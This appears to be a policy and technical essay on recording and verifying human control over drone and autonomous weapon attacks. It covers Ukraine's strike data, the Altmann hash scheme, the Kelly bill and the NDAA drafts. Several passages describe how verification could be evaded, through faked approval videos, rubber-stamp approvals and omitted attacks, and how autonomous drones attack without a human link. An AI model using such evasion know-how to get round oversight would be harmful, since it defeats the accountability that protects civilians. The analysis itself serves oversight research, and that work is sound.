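Drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, and Ukraine recorded every strike, according to the President of Ukraine (2026). The 2026 total had passed 2 million by mid-November. The monthly figure rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October, or roughly 8,300 a day. If analysts spent five minutes on each hit, reviewing October's strikes would have required about 86 people on eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for an army at war, which suggests that combat leaves time to record attacks and check the recordings, at least for drones with cameras.

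### What the videos leave out

The scheme already has some of what an audit needs. The unit sends its video to outside analysts, and their findings affect what the unit receives. But the analysts check whether the strike worked. A video of a burning truck does not show how long the pilot studied the truck, whether software proposed it as a target, or who approved the attack.

When the soldier in the April video saw the drone, he threw his hands above his head and began to run. To award points, an analyst needs to know whether the drone killed or disabled him. An auditor of human control would ask whether the pilot saw the raised hands as surrender or panic, and whether there was still time to turn the drone away. The law of war protects a soldier who clearly surrenders, but not one who is trying to escape. The same video could help show whether there was time to turn away, if someone examined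 it for that purpose.

The scheme also gives units no reason to submit misses, aborted attacks or strikes on the wrong vehicle. An auditor who had only the successful strikes could not work out how often pilots decided against an attack. California's disengagement reports, despite their faults, at least included the miles driven in autonomous mode.

Rewards can distort behaviour as well as the record. One soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that they attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Other soldiers were positive about the scheme, so this may not be typical. A second attack can make military sense, because the enemy may repair a damaged vehicle. But awarding more points for "destroyed" than for "hit" gives units a reason to attack again even when doing so makes no military sense.

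Officials adjust the points to change what units attack. The reward for killing a soldier rose from 2 points to 6 and later to 12. In April 2026 the ministry made drone operators worth twice as much as infantry, and in December it offered short-range air defence units five times the usual points for shooting down jet-powered drones. "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes," Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, told the BBC.

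That influence matters most when the operator is unsure what a target is. If hitting the van in the invented engagement would earn double points because it carried a drone crew, the operator has a reason to see a pole on its roof as an antenna. Analysts might spot the mistake in the video, but only after the strike. The points can also encourage restraint. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, so a pilot has a reason to notice raised hands.

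### Attacks that continue without the operator

How much the operator sees depends on the link. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable that carries the signal, so jamming does not affect them. They now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 per cent, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). If the cable holds, the operator can watch until impact and the control station can record the whole attack.

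Some longer-range drones use satellite internet. Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, describes the Zozulia, an attack drone whose pilot may be in a control room anywhere in Ukraine. The control room can store the video and the pilot's commands even though the drone destroys itself. But satellite links also fail. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Fast-Moving Drones Face Starlink Shutdowns at 130–161 km/h, Zelenskyy Warns* reports that Starlink cuts out when drones fly at 130–161 km/h.

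Many Ukrainian drones can therefore finish an attack alone. The operator finds and marks a target, and the drone's software tracks it and steers until impact, even if the video and command links fail. In the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, gave the example of the Hornet, which can lose its satellite link in a steep dive. He stressed that a person still chooses the target.

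Suppose the link in the invented engagement fails 15 seconds before the weapon strikes. The console would have no video of those seconds, and the operator could not have stopped the attack if a child had run up to the van. An auditor therefore could not infer anything about the operator's judgment from the lack of an abort command in that time. But if operators knew that the link usually failed at about that point, the auditor could ask whether it was reasonable to approve an attack when they would probably have no video of the last 15 seconds.

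Weapons that choose their own targets leave much less evidence of human control. In 2024 a Ukrainian company sent ten drones towards the front near Bakhmut with no link to an operator, set to attack whatever they found. Piloted drones sent afterwards found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, according to Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The account comes from the company's owner, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and the military did not answer questions about it. The second flight could show some of the damage, but not why the first drones chose those targets or whether they hit anyone who got away.

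On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators concluded that it was fully autonomous, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The drones in the attack had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas, and this drone's group of about six sent no radio signals. An operator would have programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software probably picked out an object it had been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks.

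Wreckage without an antenna is good evidence that nobody could steer or stop the weapon after launch. But the newspaper's photographs show other, unexploded drones from the attack, and the findings come from one side in the war. The records of who chose the petrol station, and what they knew about the people there, would be in Russia.

Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal. But Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Outsiders would need records of those tests to tell whether a person still makes the final decision.

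| Weapon | What the operator can see | What may survive the explosion | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone | The attack until impact, if the cable holds | Video and commands at the control station | What lay outside the camera's view |
| Drone that locks on to a chosen target | The attack until the link fails | The choice of target, the last image received, the time the link failed | Whether the drone stayed on that target, and who came near it |
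| Drone that chooses its own target, with no link | Nothing after launch | The route, permitted target types and software version; video from a later flight; parts of the wreckage | What the drone detected, and why it attacked |

The legal commentary *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that after a jammed mission, nobody can verify what the drone saw or targeted. This is slightly overstated, because a second drone can film the result and an unexploded one may still hold data. But it is right that once the link fails, only what people entered before launch can count as evidence of their control. If the army did not save those entries, it may have no record of human control.

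### Capture, bandwidth and false time

Unlike an airline, which wants investigators to find its recorder, an army may prefer that nobody finds the one in its weapon. Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images in the Zaporizhzhia drone because its computer was not encrypted, and they learned from its code what kinds of target it attacked. They would have learned more from a readable log. An army can encrypt a log so that only its headquarters can open it. The maps and targeting software are harder to protect because the drone has to read them in flight.

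Storage is a smaller problem. If video takes up 2 megabits per second, a half-hour flight produces 450 megabytes. At that rate, video of the flights that led to all of October's hits would fill about 116 terabytes, which half a dozen large hard drives could hold. Sending the video is harder, because a crew with 10 megabits per second to spare would need six minutes to upload one flight and might need the connection for its next mission. A list of approvals, warnings and times would be only a few kilobytes, so the crew could send that first.

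Jamming also threatens the clocks. Satellite navigation receivers get the time from the same signals as their position, so false signals can corrupt both. Murdoch (2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that these drones can now find their way by comparing the ground with stored images. These images can replace the position signal, but they do not supply the time. A simple solution is to set the drone's clock from the console before launch and ignore satellite time during the flight. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million would drift by less than a tenth of a second in an hour, which is accurate enough to put an approval and a launch in the right order.

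### Deception and unknown outcomes

A record can accurately preserve false information, whether it comes from enemy deception or from mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos describes leading a US Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 (Ramos, 2026). Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. A perfect log would have shown that he checked several sources and that they all agreed. An auditor should therefore record a wrong target separately from a failure of human control, since either can happen without the other.

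The enemy can also attack trust in the record. *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation*, from Ukraine's state news agency Ukrinform, describes an invented story about a website that supplied stock and AI-generated strike footage. Ukrinform found no sign that the site existed. But units that earn equipment for videos have a motive to fake them, and two videos from different drones are harder to fake than one.

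In civil transport, investigators can usually visit the scene, but many Ukrainian strikes land in places under Russian control, where Ukrainian investigators cannot go. A surveillance drone can film a body from above, but the footage may not show who the person was. The term "hit" means only that the drone reached its target, which it may not have destroyed.

People who investigate attacks on civilians often have no access to the attacker's data. *Killzone* (2025), by the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, explains how investigators can judge from a drone's behaviour whether an operator was still in control when it struck. The group treats this behaviour as additional evidence but not as sufficient proof.

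### Thirty engagements without a failure

An army might defend a new weapon by reporting that it has attacked 30 times without hitting a wrong target. If the engagements are independent, that record shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the weapon's failure rate is below about 10 per cent. For a true failure rate p, the chance of no failures in n engagements is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, which is about 3/n unless n is small.

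| Engagements without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A weapon that has hit no wrong targets in 30 engagements could still hit the wrong target almost one time in ten. An airline with 10,000 flights and no failures could rule out a failure rate above about three in 10,000. An army would need 10,000 engagements without an error to support the same claim, and few weapons are used that often.

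These bounds also assume that someone would notice every failure. If observers detected only one wrong target in ten, 10,000 engagements with no detected failures would rule out only failure rates above 0.3 per cent, and 30 would rule out only rates above 95 per cent.

Combining engagements from different places gives a larger sample but can hide a high failure rate in one of them. Suppose 25 of the 30 attacks were on tanks in open country and five were in a town. The upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5 per cent for all 30 attacks, but 45 per cent for the five in the town. Companies made the same error when they mixed city and freeway miles to compare self-driving cars.

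Different rules of engagement make the totals even harder to interpret. One force may let operators attack any vehicle in a closed area, while another requires them to identify a weapon first. The same strike on an unarmed van could count as correct for the first force and as a failure for the second. The engagements also aren't fully independent if every drone runs the same software, because a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. The ten drones near Bakhmut therefore provided less evidence than ten separate trials would have.

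Ukraine's piloted drones carry out enough attacks to allow precise statistics. October's 257,264 hits could support an upper bound of about one failure per 86,000 hits, but only if independent checks had found no wrong targets among them. The points scheme does not provide those checks.

### What armed forces already record

Military officials can reply that their forces already record much of what they do. Aircraft with cockpit video have done so for decades, as the recordings from Tarnak Farm and Basra showed, and Ukraine's camera drones do so too. Fedorov told the BBC that 90 to 95 per cent of fighting units took part in the points scheme, and Averre reports that Ukrainian software analyses more than 100,000 battlefield video streams a month. Ukraine also lets Denmark and selected British companies train AI on a platform that draws on this footage. An army that can share the benefits of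 its recordings with foreign companies could probably also let a vetted inspector see some of them.

Such an inspection could be done with a small staff. Spending an hour on each of a random 1 per cent of October's hits would take about ten inspectors a day. They would also need data from the operator's console, which the strike videos lack, and a sample of the attacks that operators called off.

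The reply is weaker for drones that lose their link, because the record stops before the attack ends. It fails for weapons that choose targets with no link at all, unless the army keeps what people entered before launch. Ukraine's experience also does not show that other armies film as much. Ukrainian units have an unusually strong reason to upload their videos, because they receive more drones for doing so.

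## Proposals for records of human control over weapons

An army that films its attacks has to convince outsiders that nobody has edited the film, and it will not want to release it while an enemy could use it. To solve both problems, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that the army immediately compute and store a short code from each recording. An outside body would collect the codes periodically and could ask for the recordings months later. Altmann restated the scheme in *Verification Is Possible* (2024).

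### Checking attacks after the fact

The scheme would enforce a treaty requiring a responsible person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, with exceptions for close-in defences such as the Phalanx gun. Inspectors could not verify compliance in advance, because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. Armies would be unlikely to let foreigners read that software, and could install a different version after the inspectors left. Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose that inspectors check attacks after they happen.

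The operator's console would store what the screen showed, video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands going in and out, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The recording would start just before the operator selected a target and end shortly after the command to attack. The weapon would separately record its own actions, such as launching a missile, and their times. The state would keep both "black boxes".

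The console and the weapon would each compute a hash of their own recording. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, the hash. Changing a single pixel of the video would produce a completely different hash, and nobody could rebuild the video from the hash. Each device would store its hash and a time stamp in a "glass box" that inspectors could read. Immediately after the attack, the console would also send its hash to the weapon, which would store a copy to show that the two had been in contact.

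Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the codes on visits to bases or download them from a national server. Later, they would choose some attacks, either at random or because something looked suspicious, and ask for the original recordings. Altmann suggests waiting months, but probably not much more than a year. The inspectors would then recompute the hashes and compare them with the codes they had collected.

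Two codes for each of Ukraine's 257,264 hits in October 2026 would take up about 16 megabytes, compared with about 116 terabytes for the video.

### The invented engagement under the scheme

Suppose that a reusable drone fired the missile in the invented engagement, and that the console stopped recording one second after the approval.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 s | The system proposes the van; the operator opens the feed at 3 seconds and approves at 7 | The console's black box stores the screen, the operator's hands and the commands |
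| 8 s | The console stops recording | Its glass box stores the hash and the time |
| 9 s | The drone fires the missile | The drone's black box stores the launch, and its glass box stores the hash and the time |
| 10 s | The console sends its code to the drone | The drone's glass box stores a copy |
| Two weeks later | Inspectors visit the base | The treaty organisation copies the codes |
| Nine months later | Inspectors choose this attack at random | The state hands over the originals, and the inspectors compute the hashes again |

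If the hashes matched, the inspectors could watch a hand approve the attack before the launch and see the image of the van that the operator saw. The minimum log under the EU AI Act would show them less. They would also check that the console's time stamp was earlier than the drone's, so the two clocks would have to agree to within a second.

But the recording would end before the missile left the drone, so it would miss the 31 seconds in which the operator might have cancelled the attack. The console could record until impact, though it would have to hash the recording in two parts so that the first hash still came before the launch.

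The check is weaker if the weapon destroys itself, as many of Ukraine's attack drones do. The drone would send its data to the console before the attack, and the console would compute both hashes, so one computer, controlled by one army, would produce both halves of the evidence. Altmann lists the rules for such weapons among the parts of the scheme that still need work.

### False, missing and thoughtless approvals

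A matching hash proves that nobody has changed a file since the device computed the hash, but not that the original file was genuine. An army could let software choose and attack targets, then have a computer generate a video of someone approving the targets. The scheme makes this harder because the console has to send the hash to the weapon within moments of the attack. A computer could still prepare a false file in that time, so inspectors would also need cameras and clocks that the army could not tamper with.

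An easier way to cheat would be to have a soldier press the button whenever the software chose a target. The recording would be genuine and the hashes would match. Inspectors would have to judge from the recording of the screen and the soldier's hands whether the soldier had controlled anything, and the scheme gives them no standard for deciding, such as a minimum time. The scheme also does not record where the soldier was looking.

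Attacks missing from the records are a separate problem. Suppose an army lists 10,000 attacks, and 1 per cent of them had no human control. Inspectors who could recognise such an attack, and who checked 300 at random, would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But they could not select an attack that the army had left off the list.

One common technique is to compute each code partly from the previous one, so that deleting an entry breaks every later code. This would expose an attack whose entry someone had deleted, but not an attack by a drone that never had a glass box.

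Altmann proposes looking for evidence outside the list. Inspectors could gather witness statements and search the internet. They could also investigate reactions that seemed too fast for a person, or a swarm that split into more groups than a plausible number of operators could handle. States would exchange information about their remotely controlled weapons, accept visits to their bases and let inspectors observe manoeuvres.

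Outside evidence could reveal that attacks were missing from an army's list even if it covered few attacks. If an army had left one attack in ten off its list, and human rights groups had documented 50 typical strikes, there would be only about a 0.5 per cent chance that all 50 were on the list (0.9⁵⁰). Matching a strike to an entry would be difficult. Ukraine recorded a hit about every ten seconds in October, so almost any time a witness gave would fit some entry. The army would have to produce the recording for that entry, and the inspectors would have to check that it showed the right place.

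Altmann says that an enemy who stole the codes would gain no useful intelligence. This is true of the video, but the time stamps could reveal how often an army attacked and when it paused. An enemy might also guess the contents of a very short file. If the drone's file contained only its serial number, a launch code and a time to the millisecond, a computer could try all 86.4 million milliseconds in a day for each likely serial number. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it would prevent such guessing.

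Altmann believes the scheme could verify human control with an "adequate degree of certainty", but acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and test the equipment. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann has the stronger argument about verifying whether a person gave a command, at least for reusable weapons with a working link, but hashes help much less in determining whether that person exercised judgment.

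The same method could cover weapons that choose their own targets. Before launch, the console could hash the area, time limit and permitted targets that the commander entered. The army could not later replace them with stricter limits to make an attack look like a malfunction.

### A black box for robots

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight recorder. It would continuously store a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out why the robot had hurt someone. The word "ethical" refers to this purpose, as the box would not assess whether the robot's actions were ethical.

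A weapon with such a recorder could preserve what its software detected and why it chose the van. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would capture this information only if it appeared on the operator's screen. But Winfield and Jirotka were mainly concerned with learning from accidents involving civilian robots. A drone would often destroy its recorder on impact, and the recorder would show little of what the operator saw. An army that wanted to hide an attack could also alter the data, a problem the glass boxes address.

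### Directive 3000.09 and the order to rewrite it

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main policy on them, Directive 3000.09, "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. But senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military uses it. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

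Congress has gradually demanded more information about how the Pentagon applies the directive, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Since the 2026 defence act, it must also notify the committees of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that gives the reasons and expected duration. An auditor would learn from these documents who had approved a type of weapon, but not who controlled a particular attack.

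The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No updated version had appeared publicly by early December. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so part of the new policy on military AI may stay secret.

The memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" but blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It does not mention keeping records of attacks. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties.

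Rewriting the directive could settle some questions that an auditor cannot answer from a log. Under the directive, an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one, so even a complete record of the attack would not show whether the operator had complied.

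*Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data and selects targets. If the Pentagon agreed, its rules on autonomous weapons could apply to the software that proposed the van as well as to the drone that attacked it.

### Senator Kelly's bill

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) in the U.S. Senate on 4 June 2026, the day before Trump's order. The bill would require the Pentagon's autonomous weapons and AI capabilities to let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It defines this as an informed ability to understand the weapon's operational context, supervise and stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law.

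The bill would require weapons to keep records of "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions". The records would have to allow a later review of whether the weapon had met the bill's requirements. The bill is clearer on recording human involvement than the EU AI Act, which expressly requires high-risk systems to log a person's involvement in only one case.

For the invented engagement, the records should include the van's score, the threshold and the approval at 7 seconds. Opening the sensor feed is an operator action, so the log should also include that. The bill does not expressly mention what the screen showed, how many other proposals were waiting or whether a cancel control was working. A reviewer could argue that the record would be insufficient without these details, but a manufacturer might not anticipate that argument before building the console.

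"Decision logic" is also hard to record for software whose engineers cannot fully explain its choices. The bill does not specify whether the Pentagon would have to keep everything needed to rerun the software or could save only a one-line explanation that the software generated.

All the design requirements, including the one on records, apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". Some flexibility is reasonable, because a small drone that explodes cannot preserve everything it detected. But the console survives, and it would be hard to argue that storing a few kilobytes of approvals is impracticable. The bill gives no outside body the power to reject a claim that it is. It also does not set a retention period, require hashes or say who would review the records.

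A separate section would create a central repository for incidents. The Pentagon would have to require reports of malfunctions, unintended behaviour, failures in human-machine interaction, and cases where a system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed".

That phrase would cover many of the cases that California stopped collecting when it limited its reports to system failures. If the software proposed an ordinary van as a target when the rules protected it, and the operator rejected the proposal, the unit would have to report it even if the software had worked as designed. But the section does not require a count of all proposals, so analysts could not calculate an error rate from the reports alone.

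Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to model its reporting on aviation's "to the extent practicable". In US aviation, NASA, rather than the regulator, receives pilots' confidential reports and removes their names. The bill would let the Pentagon run its own repository and would not require it to remove names.

Under the bill, operators could report concerns about a weapon's reliability or its controls "without fear of reprisal". This would help someone who thought a warning was too easy to miss. It would not clearly protect an operator who reported approving the wrong target, although the repository needs such admissions and just culture is meant to encourage them. The bill also does not specify a penalty for a commander who retaliates.

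Outsiders would learn little from the repository. The Pentagon would brief the defence committees on trends and corrective action at least twice a year, but those briefings would be classified. Secrecy is reasonable for the details of individual attacks, but the bill could have required a public count of incidents by type. It does require the Pentagon to publish its standards for testing AI components of autonomous weapons, in unclassified form as far as practicable.

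### The defence bills for 2027

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, so proposals like Kelly's have a better chance as part of that act than as separate bills. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 act on 10 June. The draft was the committee's first attempt to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons in this way, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

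The draft largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons but includes substantial parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft keeps the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", the duty to keep records and the incident repository. The association says the records cover target selection data and logic but does not mention operator actions. If the final law left out operator actions, the Pentagon could comply by recording the software in detail and almost nothing about the operator.

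The committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has one section on autonomous weapons policy and another on human oversight of the use of force. It would bar the military from using AI to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and from using it to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the Pentagon to use autonomy and AI as much as possible.

The House version, H.R. 8800, would give the Pentagon a year from enactment to update its policy on autonomous weapons. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the committee's draft would require the new policy to include procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. Those procedures would help an auditor find the right person to question, but they would not provide the data to check that person's answers unless the Pentagon chose to require that as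 well. Basumallik and colleagues found the Senate draft much more detailed.

The House had passed its bill by late July, according to *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure* (Ioanes, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing it with the Senate committee's version. Kelly's provisions on records and incidents had therefore survived the Senate committee but had not yet become law.

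The Pentagon's broader position favours speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This argument applies more to reviews before fielding than to logs, because equipment can save records automatically without slowing an attack. But requiring logging in each new weapon could delay its delivery.

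Critics say the Senate text would leave gaps even if it survives. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it does not address the existing waiver process, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still exempt an urgently needed weapon from review. The Arms Control Association notes that the office responsible for testing these weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. That office's testers are best placed to find out, before a weapon enters service, whether the weapon's records are good enough for a review.

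Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to update them as the technology changed. That makes sense for design requirements, but changing what a log contains too often would make it harder to compare operators' behaviour from year to year.

Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) expressly covers semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets. It would give the Pentagon 90 days to write rules on the chain of command for each system. Kelly's bill covers any "artificial intelligence capability" but does not define the term, so the Pentagon could dispute whether a targeting platform such as Maven is included.

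### The UN decision of November 2026

US law would not bind other countries' armies. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

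The decision therefore leaves every question about records open. The experts could require states to keep a record of each attack, or could set out only a general principle of human control. If they require records, they will have to decide what the records must contain, how long states must keep them and whether anyone outside the state may inspect them. Altmann notes that the earlier talks took place under a convention whose members decide by consensus. If the same rule applies to the new text, a single government could block inspections.

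Altmann also suggests a version that would not need a treaty. States could voluntarily deposit their hashes with a trusted intermediary, which would confirm on request that a recording was authentic. If relatives of the people in the van accused an army of attacking without human approval, the army could release the recording, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had changed it since the army deposited its hash. But a government could refuse to release the recording.
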